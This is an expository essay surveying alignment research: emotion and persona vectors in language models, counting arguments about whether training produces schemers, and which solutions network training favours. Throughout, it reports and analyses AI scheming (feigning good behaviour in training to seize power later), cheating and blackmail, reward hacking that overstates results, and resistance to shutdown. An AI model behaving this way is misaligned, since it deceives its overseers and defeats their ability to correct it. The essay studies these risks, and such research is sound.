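Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, a direction along which they could measure or increase the model's activity. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only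 the dose changed the activity along these vectors.

Researchers had the Assistant choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" emotion vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model cheated on tasks or used blackmail.

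Another possible explanation for the ratings is that the vector made the activity itself seem more pleasant without giving the Assistant anything like a mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text and don't continuously track the state of any one character, including the Assistant. They add that the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

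These experiments used a post-trained model, so they don't establish when the vectors formed. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detect emotion as accurately from the activity of pretrained models as from that of models trained to follow instructions. This result fits the persona view, but any network that predicts human writing well would probably encode emotion, even if the Assistant's behaviour didn't depend on it.

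*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides stronger evidence for this view. Its researchers took vectors for character traits from early in pretraining and found that adding them to the fully trained model still changed how strongly it expressed those traits. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The word "only" goes beyond the experiment, which shows that the early vectors still work but not that later training adds nothing else.

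Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in several models' internal activity that seems to encode being an AI assistant, and shifting the activity the opposite way made the models respond as if they were not AIs. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that all this work may overcount features inherited from pretraining, because those may be easier to interpret than new ones. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, but these often concerned behaviour central to an assistant, such as refusing requests.

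### Human-like by default, but not necessarily good

If the persona view is right, human-like traits are typical of models that developers pretrain on human text and then train to converse. Marks and colleagues write that they wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. Traits of familiar fictional AIs should also be common, because post-training establishes early that the Assistant is an AI, and the pretraining text contains many stories about AIs like HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

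The view that AI assistants inherit human-like characters differs from alignment by default, the idea that ordinary training produces an AI with roughly the motives its developers intended. An inherited character could be a bad one, because human writing contains tyrants and swindlers as well as kind people. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange and unpredictable goals. If Marks and colleagues are right, the danger would be easier to look for but just as real.

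Even a decent character might be unsuitable. Most people in stories resent mistreatment and don't want to die, so a network that simulates an ordinary person in the Assistant's position might produce resentment or resistance to shutdown. Training the Assistant to deny having feelings could make this worse if the denial fits a character who has feelings and hides them. Developers may want an AI that is comfortable with being switched off or modified and can coordinate with many copies of itself, but few fictional characters are like this. On the persona view, such traits are targeted dispositions, and developers would have to add examples of them to the training text.

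### The case that alignment nearly comes by default

Optimists can accept all this and still argue that a model's character comes mostly from human text. One commenter compared a model trained on English with an imaginary one trained on the writings of Klingons, the aliens from *Star Trek*. Both could learn chemistry, but only the English model would learn to predict how people respond to moral dilemmas, because its training text contains many such responses. Developers can then use prompts or reinforcement learning to turn those predictions into actions. They don't have to write out human values, because the network has already learned to model people who hold them.

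Another argument for this view is that good traits tend to go together in people. Someone who is patient, honest about mistakes and careful with other people's money is unlikely to be planning a massacre. Training on demonstrations of good conduct in ordinary situations should therefore favour characters who also behave well in unusual ones. An AI that was kind only in training would need a more complicated character, which fewer people in the training text would resemble.

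OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives the optimists some support. Researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on as many about AIs behaving badly, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. During reinforcement learning, scores improved on every chat test of alignment except a blackmail scenario. At least in this case, training for capability didn't generally make the model behave worse in conversation.

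The same experiment fits poorly with the persona view, which predicts that training on stories about bad AIs should affect a model's behaviour. The stories did affect answers to multiple-choice questions that closely resembled them. But on most of the chat tests, the two copies trained on stories scored about the same, and on tests where the models used tools to carry out tasks, all three copies had similar averages. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens of stories may have been too few, and that the models might have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

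Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) disputes the optimists' conclusion. Its author attributes the misconduct of current models mainly to reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where flawed grading rewards work that only looks good. The author judges that training the Assistant's character hasn't overcome this. The author describes the misconduct as more like the product of subconscious drives combined with motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models have coherent hostile goals.

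Because AI models learn from human text, there is good reason to expect that they will understand decency and often act on it. This expectation is weaker where training repeatedly rewards something else. If a model with a kind character is rewarded thousands of times for overstating results, its character may become less honest, or it may learn to overstate results while the rest of its character stays the same.

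### Whether anything else has goals

If the Assistant is a character, something like an actor might be behind it. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has goals apart from those of the characters it simulates. If it doesn't, developers could align an AI by giving the Assistant good intentions, but if it does, that might not be enough.

The masked shoggoth, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, represents one extreme. A drawing from February 2023, reproduced in the RLHF Book's history of the image, labels the monster as pretraining, a small human face as fine-tuning, and a smiley on a stick as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Marks and colleagues use the image for the view that the network has alien goals, plays the Assistant only because this serves those goals, and might stop playing it in an unusual enough situation.

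At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system running a simulation. Every goal belongs to a character inside the simulation, and the network doesn't manipulate the Assistant, just as the laws of physics don't manipulate people. Post-training changes which characters appear and might add something like a content filter, but it doesn't create a new agent.

Many possibilities lie between these extremes. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob would honestly say he didn't know. The system would deceive users even though neither character lied, so examining the characters' honesty would not reveal the deception.

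Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly behave like pretrained ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This is evidence against the network having strong goals of its own, since one might expect such goals to show up in other kinds of text too.

In a coin-flip experiment, by contrast, the Assistant's preferences affected the model's predictions of what a user would say. The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task it tends to like and one it dislikes, with a coin to decide between them, and cut the message off just before the user announces the result. In one example, the model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the task it liked and 1% to the other. The pattern held across 50 versions, while the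 pretrained model usually gave each side about 50%. The network might have acquired the preferences itself, it might have learned to predict stories that go well for the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over to the other characters it simulates.

G. and Lindsey found further signs that post-training changes more than which character the network simulates. They measured entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. Post-trained models were more confident when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's answer to the same question. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, this gap was essentially absent after pretraining. It appeared after training on demonstrations, but only in the Assistant's part of the conversation. Training on preferences between responses extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning widened it.

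They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character toward "enaction", in which the model treats its outputs as its own actions. But models that developers told to play pirates or scientists also recognised their own text in this sense, and heavy training on the Assistant's replies might simply make a model more confident about such text. The results count against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a neutral simulator, but recognising one's own writing isn't the same as having a goal, so they aren't evidence of a hidden agent with plans of its own.

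### As reinforcement learning grows

Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without any characters to start from. Networks that began with random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues nevertheless expect post-training to reuse the characters a language model already has, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers instead of growing new limbs. In most post-training, the desired responses are also ones that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly write.

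Both reasons could weaken. More reinforcement learning gives a network more opportunity to learn something new, though it is unclear how much networks already learn this way. In one study, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Future training might also involve work for which no human character is a useful guide, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. However, each new generation of models is trained on text about earlier AI assistants, which could give the network a ready-made character for work that no person does.

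Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the persona view became a worse guide to AI behavior during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. That is an informal judgement, and the o3 snapshots described earlier are a reason for caution, because later snapshots followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. This doesn't refute the persona view, since a network could simulate a character who cares about grades, but it suggests that pretraining text may have less influence on the character after a long training run.

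The Assistant could also change gradually without anything replacing it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which a commenter quoted in reply to the post, training first gives an AI the identity of a helpful, honest assistant, then slowly distorts it. The AI's idea of honesty expands to include convenient phrasing. It first gathers resources to help people, but because reasoning about why takes effort, it eventually gathers them for their own sake. One of the post's authors compared the result to a mammal's forelimb, which can look nothing like the ancestral limb it developed from. If that happens, knowing that an AI began as a human-like character would do little to help predict its behavior.

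## Whether counting possible minds predicts what training produces

If long training can distort the character an AI starts with, predicting its motives requires another basis. One proposal is to use a counting argument, which means inferring how likely training is to produce a mind with some property from how many possible minds have it, without modelling how training searches. The best-known example concerns schemers.

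### The strict argument and the hazy one

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines developers who reward an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode. To score well, an AI that isn't scheming must want something fairly specific: the coins, the reward, or something that nearly always comes with the coins. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future, because any of these could give it a reason to do well in training and gain power later. Most of the possible high-scoring AIs are therefore schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

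Counting only AIs that perform well improves on the blind draw described earlier, but it still assumes that the AI pursues goals and that scheming is a good strategy for a wide range of them.

Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the strict argument. That argument works only if training is equally likely to select each high-scoring model, and schemers may differ from other models in ways that affect selection. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob much prefers Mexican food, the ratio hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might reasonably divide their probability among cuisines instead of among restaurants.

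Selection can also overcome a very lopsided count of possible goals. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent halved this ratio, 100 steps would make the odds even, and 110 would make them 1,024 to 1 against scheming. As he understands it, training a very large model can take more than a million steps. But the steps reduce the ratio only if something makes schemers score worse or makes them harder for training to reach.

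Carlsmith is persuaded by a version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters in this version. For example, Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that an AI performs well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, since so few goals would lead to that.

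He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether it persuades him partly because people around him take scheming seriously. Drawing on other arguments as well, he estimates that a goal-directed AI that understands its situation has about a 25% chance of being a schemer if developers train it with standard methods.

### The same reasoning applied to memorisation

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody about overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, meaning a particular output for each input, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. More functions overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce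 overfitting.

They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. If each pair could be assigned any of those sums, the number of possible functions would be

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of those problems correctly. By a standard approximation, about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions also gets more than half of the other problems right. Belrose and Pope used an approximation because the share was too small for the mathematical software they tried. The real network nevertheless generalised to problems it hadn't seen.

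With suitable settings, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse. The parody also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those functions are bad.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples while still fitting the training data. The resulting networks scored nearly perfectly in training but below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%. Many of the poisoned networks had parameters close to those that ordinary training found. In this setting, severe overfitting is a targeted disposition, one that networks can have but that the researchers had to search for.

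Belrose and Pope think the parody defeats the hazy argument too. There are also many ways to overfit while scoring well in training, and many researchers once expected large networks to overfit.

A defender can accept the comparison and still keep the hazy argument. Before anyone had trained large networks, it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability, and experiments then showed it was less of a problem than expected. On this reading, the parody shows that evidence can quickly overturn a hazy count, but not that the count was worthless before the evidence arrived or that the same evidence rules out schemers.

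### Equal chances for which options?

According to Belrose and Pope, both the argument for schemers and the parody rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for dice only because manufacturers design them to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would wrongly predict that dice often balance on their corners. We would also give every event a 50% chance if we applied it to the options "it happens" and "it doesn't".

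*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. How likely is a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? If you pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is ⅓. If you pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is ½. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle, the answer is ¼. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord.

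The same thing happens with motives. Suppose ten goals would earn an AI full reward, of which one is honest, one is reward-seeking and eight lead to scheming.

| What gets an equal chance | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Each of the ten goals | 80% |
| Each kind of motive: honest, reward-seeking or scheming | 33% |
| Performing well for its own sake, or as a means to later power | 50% |
| Each goal, after splitting every schemer goal into ten by how far ahead it looks | 98% |

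The AI and its training are the same in every row. The strict argument works only if there is a reason to prefer the first row, and the length of the list isn't one.

But giving up the principle of indifference altogether is also a problem, because a detective with a thousand suspects and no clues can hardly do better than spread suspicion widely. The paradoxes show that equal probabilities need a justification, but they don't imply that an event is unlikely just because nobody can justify a probability for it.

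Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for expecting scheming doesn't justify so low a figure, so their estimate has to rest on their separate claims about which solutions neural networks favour.

### Whether a goal is a part that one could swap

The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying indifference only to variables that explain the others. Some discussions of scheming assume that an AI has a "goal slot", a separate part whose contents could be replaced without changing the machinery for achieving goals. If so, the goal would explain the behaviour. Huemer's rule would then allow counting goals but not behaviours, so the parody, which counts behaviours, would no longer apply.

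Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, and they argue that it wouldn't save the strict argument anyway, because networks are unlikely to have goal slots. They think an AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that people may describe the resulting pattern as a goal. They cite Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully separate goal-achiever would be inefficient because it would have to keep information that might be useful for any possible goal and couldn't take shortcuts suited to the tasks it actually faces.

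They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in any general way. In their example, a hospital's planning system has a language model propose many plans for an operation, and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals to choose from, the system would pick strange plans that exploit errors in the second network, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery, because the second network was trained on past medical plans, and nothing in that training would make it rate blackmail especially well.

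This example shows that finding a scoring rule inside a network isn't enough to predict what the whole system will do. The hospital system doesn't reason about the effects of its actions, so the example is weaker evidence about agents that can. A person saving for a house may cancel a holiday, change jobs and read about mortgages, and the goal explains all this better than a list of habits would. Fixed habits also don't easily explain how the o3 snapshots responded to new beliefs about the grader.

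Carlsmith thinks an AI's goals will quite likely be hard to separate from its abilities and habits. Scheming requires only that the AI can plan for a long-term goal, whether or not its network represents that goal separately. The strict counting argument also assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal on a list, which is hard to defend if goals develop gradually out of habits.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because in the wild both snap at the same things. They answer that there is no precise fact about what a frog aims at, and that evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But if someone in a laboratory flicks black pellets past the frog, it matters which description fits better.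 The main worry about scheming is likewise about what an AI would do in situations its training didn't include, such as a real chance to take power.

### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

In the discussion of the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, an earlier proponent of the counting argument, objected that the parody counts functions when it should count parameter settings. A function specifies only which output goes with each input. A network's parameters encode a procedure for computing the function, and many different settings can compute the same one. Simpler functions tend to have more settings, because a short procedure leaves more of the network free to vary without changing the output.

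Suppose a tiny network stores 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition takes 100 of them, and the other 900 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement the rule. Memorising the training examples takes 600 bits, and the remaining 400 determine the answers to all other problems, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings memorise. The rule therefore has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings as memorising. A third kind of network might use the rule on the training examples and answer all other problems some other way. If recognising the training examples takes 30 more bits than the rule alone, the rule still has about a billion times as many settings as this third kind.

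A count over parameter settings can therefore predict generalisation, so the parody doesn't refute every counting argument. But the argument for scheming now needs the premise that more parameter settings produce schemers than honest models. That is much less obvious than the fact that a list of possible goals contains more schemer goals than honest ones.

Suppose specifying an honest goal takes 20 bits in the toy network. A schemer can use whatever goal the spare bits happen to encode, but it needs 30 bits for the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Honest settings then outnumber schemer settings by 1,024 to 1. If the two numbers were swapped, schemer settings would outnumber honest ones by the same ratio. The result depends on how simply a real network can represent each kind of AI, and no one in this exchange offered measurements of that.

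### How far scheming resembles overfitting

Some defenders reply that modern networks generalise only because engineers learned to prevent overfitting. Before they had those techniques, it would have been reasonable to expect networks to overfit, and developers might now be in a similar position with scheming.

Large image classifiers can memorise random labels even when engineers use standard methods to discourage overfitting, yet the same classifiers generalise well when trained on real labels. Those methods must therefore be only part of the reason training favours real patterns.

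However, overfitting was comparatively easy to detect. An overfitted network scores badly on examples held back from training, so engineers could make a change and check whether the score improved. A schemer that recognised such a test would try to do well on it.

This also weakens the parody's main evidence. A memorising network fails on new examples because it has learned nothing that connects them to the stored answers. A schemer could succeed on new examples of the same kind because it works out what its developers want in each case. Good scores on new examples therefore rule out pure memorisation, but they don't distinguish an honest AI from a schemer.

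The poisoned networks fit the training data nearly perfectly, yet ordinary training avoided them, so something other than fit made the difference. This is a reason to doubt the stronger claim, which defenders sometimes suggest, that schemers must be common because they fit the training data as well as honest AIs do. Whatever made the difference could favour honest AIs over schemers, or the reverse.

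The coin game described earlier gives the critics some support. When researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent no longer ignored it in favour of the end of the level. A later reviewer of the essay by Belrose and Pope pointed out that the agent learned the intended behaviour even though astronomically many bizarre policies would also have matched those episodes.

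A commenter answered that the game agent was far too simple to scheme. If an AI could plan around its own training, giving the right answers would be the best way to pursue any goal, so every goal would fit the data. The commenter wasn't sure this describes today's best language models, and agreed that counting gives negligible evidence about systems where deliberate scheming isn't a real possibility.

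The coin result therefore supports optimism about ordinary generalisation mistakes more than about scheming, and it depended on someone noticing the mistake and moving the coin.

### What a count leaves out

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins for evolution to have found them. Evolution can modify existing proteins instead of assembling each one from scratch. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% similar, so a few changes to one could produce the other. AI developers likewise start from human writing and existing systems, then make changes whose results they can study.

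Gyges argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case is essentially a counting argument. They appeal to the size of the space of possible minds, but they also argue that reward shapes motives imprecisely, and the comparison with proteins doesn't rebut that second argument. Evolution can find working proteins because organisms with broken ones tend to leave fewer offspring. Training similarly finds behaviour that earns reward, but honest AIs and schemers may earn the same amount. In that case, the outcome depends on where training starts and which changes are easy to make.

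A count becomes a probability only when someone adds how likely training is to reach each of the options counted. Suppose training must end with either a schemer goal or an honest one. Let n be the number of goals of each type, and w the average probability that training reaches any given goal of that type. Then

P(schemer) = n_schemer × w_schemer / (n_schemer × w_schemer + n_honest × w_honest)

Suppose there are a million schemer goals and one honest goal.

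| How much likelier training is to reach the honest goal than any given schemer goal | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 99.9999% |
| A million times likelier | 50% |
| A billion times likelier | 0.1% |

In the strict argument, the two values of n are given and the two values of w are assumed to be equal. A ratio of a billion amounts to only about 30 halvings of the odds.

Carlsmith discusses one hypothesis that would supply the weights. In a series of papers, Chris Mingard and collaborators explored the idea that training behaves roughly as if it drew random starting parameters again and again until it found a network that already performed as well as the trained one. If that were accurate, the probability of a schemer would be

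P(schemer) = μ(high-scoring settings that scheme) / μ(all high-scoring settings)

Here μ is the probability that the starting parameter values developers draw fall in a given set of settings. It is a weighted count of settings, and the weighting is justified because drawing the starting values is an actual step of training.

Carlsmith thinks the papers provide weak evidence that the path through training doesn't matter, but he guesses that it does. Wheels were apparently hard to evolve, perhaps because organisms evolve in small steps. Training also changes a network in small steps, so it might never reach some networks that a random draw could produce. For language models, a distribution over random starting values reveals little about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning unless it also accounts for what pretraining has done.

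An example from the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* shows how counting possible minds can mislead when the count ignores the process that produces them. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because natural selection often favoured them. The example's author claims only that no one yet knows how hard it is to build a training process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people, not that training favours kindness as natural selection favoured legs.

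### What a count can still show

A commenter on the same post argued that counts remain informative even though nobody knows the right measure, meaning the right way to assign probabilities to possible minds. Under nearly any measure, the commenter argued, friendly minds would be very rare unless someone built detailed information about friendliness into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because it assumes that the measure training uses resembles a typical one. Pretraining on human writing puts a great deal of information about people into a network, so real training may be an exception.

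The author and the commenter disagreed less than this suggests. As an illustration, the commenter guessed that a random network with superhuman intelligence would have about a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, but that pretraining might raise this to roughly 20%, and later training to perhaps 50%. With numbers like these, the chance of friendliness depends almost entirely on how training changes the starting odds. The author agreed that counting possible minds gives some evidence, but thought a count should carry less weight the further it is from how developers actually train AI systems.

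The hazy argument is most useful for deciding who owes an explanation. If a developer claims that an AI is honest because it always behaved well in training, there is good reason to ask for more evidence, because many other motives would produce the same behaviour. The developer could answer with tests that distinguish honesty from those motives, or explain why training favours honesty.

Making this point doesn't always require a count. In the trading-ship experiment, two motives were enough to show that the demonstrations didn't settle which one the model would learn. A million more motives that fitted the data wouldn't have made the ambiguity any more real, though they might have made it harder to remove. But extra evidence can sometimes rule out a huge number of options at once. After a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, infinitely many values for its probability of heads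 remain possible, but one can be confident that the true value is close to 60%.

Counting also helps correct the opposite mistake of assuming that training will produce whatever developers had in mind. Belrose and Pope write that deep learning has a strong bias toward generalising in the ways humans want, citing its economic usefulness as evidence. But gradient descent is guided by what people want only as far as the data and rewards convey it. Deep learning also seems reliable partly because developers notice failures, add examples and train again. That process is much less reassuring about a motive that wouldn't affect behaviour until after the AI had passed its tests.

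## Which solutions neural network training favours

The reply to counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* depends on which solutions neural networks favour. Researchers have since studied this in small networks, where they can compare the solution that training finds with others that fit the data equally well.

### Why learning needs a bias

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, imagine an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. A learner sees three examples: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The learner must now predict what 0 gives. Each of the 16 inputs it hasn't seen could have any of 19 outputs, so the number of functions that fit the examples is

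19¹⁶ ≈ 2.88 × 10²⁰

Exactly one in 19 of these functions gives 0 for the input 0, one in 19 gives 1, and so on. A learner that weighted them all equally would learn nothing about the inputs it hadn't seen.

Most people would guess that the output always equals the input, but another rule also fits the three examples: compute x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 and keep the remainder after dividing by 19. For the input 0, it gives 9 instead of 0. Someone might prefer the first rule because it belongs to a smaller family. There are only 361 straight lines here, compared with 130,321 rules with powers of x up to the third. But the second rule also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. That family looks contrived to a person, but the three examples provide no evidence against it.

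Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because a learner still needs some assumption to infer from them what the next problem will be like. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. They imagine creatures that each compute one fixed function and die if they get the day's question wrong. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth day's question.

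### Short programs and the choice of language

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is a general method of learning that favours short programs. Each program starts with a weight equal to the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit, which is 2⁻ᴸ for a program L bits long. The learner discards programs that conflict with the data and predicts the next observation by averaging the predictions of the rest according to their weights. If "output equals input" took 20 bits to write and the cubic rule took 60, the first would start with 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times the weight of the second. Both fit the three examples, so the first would keep that advantage.

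No computer can carry out this method in full, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an answer. But it is still a useful ideal. If some 100-bit program predicts the data well, the method's total error, measured in bits, exceeds that program's by at most about 100 however long the data go on, which over a million predictions averages at most about 0.0001 bits each.

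But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language with a one-letter command for the cubic rule and no short way to write "output equals input", which would reverse the trillion-to-one advantage. Any set of preferences counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because a designer can always give the shortest codes to whatever is preferred.

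Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring a description's length relative to the background a learner already has. Three words are enough to describe *Hamlet* to someone who knows it by heart, but someone who has never heard of it would need the whole play. A pretrained network's background includes what it learned from human text, so an idea that would take a long program to write from scratch may have a short description.

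People who use such measures often ignore the choice of language, because translating from one general-purpose language to another adds only a fixed length. Carlsmith doubts that this fixed length is always harmless. If two hypotheses make different predictions, enough data will outweigh it. But an honest AI and a schemer may behave identically throughout training, in which case no amount of training data would offset a language that favours one of them.

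### The volume hypothesis

Neural networks could have a similar bias for a geometrical reason. Each possible setting of a network's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. As with the toy network in the previous section, some functions correspond to far more points than others. According to the volume hypothesis, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more of this space than those that generalise badly. Training therefore probably ends up at one that generalises well.

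If this is right, a network generalises mainly because of its architecture, and gradient descent matters less. One way to test this is "guess and check", drawing random settings until one fits the training data, then testing it on new examples. But guessing becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen training examples, and earlier studies, which used different methods and amounts of data, had produced conflicting results.

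Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found a way to estimate what guessing would produce with up to 600 examples. They used small image classifiers whose parameters could each be only +1 or −1. A program wandered through the possible settings by flipping a few parameters at a time, and avoided combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. The strength of the push needed to keep it away from a combination reveals how many settings have that combination. The longest runs took more than three weeks. For their basic network, which had about 76,000 parameters and sorted handwritten digits into ten classes, the accuracies on new digits were:

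| Training examples | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

A random setting of the weights that fits 600 examples does far better than the 10% expected from chance, so the architecture has a strong bias of its own. Gradient descent does better still, though its advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. One exception was a deeper network, where the advantage on handwritten digits fell to 8.3 points at 300 examples but rose to 12.6 at 600.

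How well guess and check works also depends on the shape of the network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified network that multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random setting chosen without looking at the data. Under somewhat different assumptions, they proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalization as the network gets deeper. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent does well in many such cases. So the volume hypothesis holds for some networks and fails for others, even in this very simple setting.

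### Measuring the region around a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) introduces a method that works on larger networks. It estimates the probability that randomly drawn starting parameters would land in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays nearly the same. The paper calls this probability the network's local volume.

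The method starts by fixing what "nearly the same" means. Scherlis and Belrose compare the probabilities that the original and altered networks assign to possible outputs, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and usually allow an average difference of 0.01. They then pick a random direction in parameter space and search for the distance r at which the network's behaviour crosses that limit. They repeat this in many directions. For a network with n parameters and k directions, the ordinary volume of the region is roughly

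V ≈ C × (r₁ⁿ + r₂ⁿ + … + rₖⁿ) / k

where C is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

Some parameters, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, have no effect on behaviour, so the distance in some directions is infinite. To keep the volume finite, Scherlis and Belrose weight each point by how likely it is as a starting value, which also makes the volume a probability.

Raising each length to the power of n causes a worse problem. With 1,000 parameters, a direction that is 10% longer than another contributes about 10⁴¹ times as much to the sum. A few rare, long directions therefore make up nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often in directions that are likely to be long, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions using information that a common training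 algorithm already records. Because the estimates are almost always too low, Scherlis and Belrose treat a higher estimate as more accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was 1 in 10^360,000,000. The negative logarithm of this probability, a kind of description length, is about 1.2 billion bits. The volume shrank during training, as expected if a network takes more bits to describe once it has learned more.

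They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, like those of Goldstein and colleagues. The poisoned network had the smaller volume at the end of training, even when they measured behaviour only on training images, where the two networks performed equally well. The result is interesting for AI safety because a schemer would also look like an honest AI on training data. Scherlis and Belrose hope such methods will eventually help detect scheming, but they haven't tested this, and a schemer might not need a more complicated network than an honest AI.

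Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strictest version of the volume hypothesis, under which training picks parameter settings exactly in proportion to their starting probability and their fit to the data. They find it more plausible that training picks whole regions of settings in proportion to their size. Their results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because they measured the neighbourhoods of particular networks, not the total volume of all networks that behave in a certain way. They also don't know how far their estimates are from the true values.

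### When the largest region isn't the best

A trained network is in a flat minimum if its training error stays low across a large region of nearby parameter values. In a sharp minimum, small parameter changes raise the error a lot. Researchers have often found that flat minima generalise better, but *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports many exceptions in experiments that varied the amount of data.

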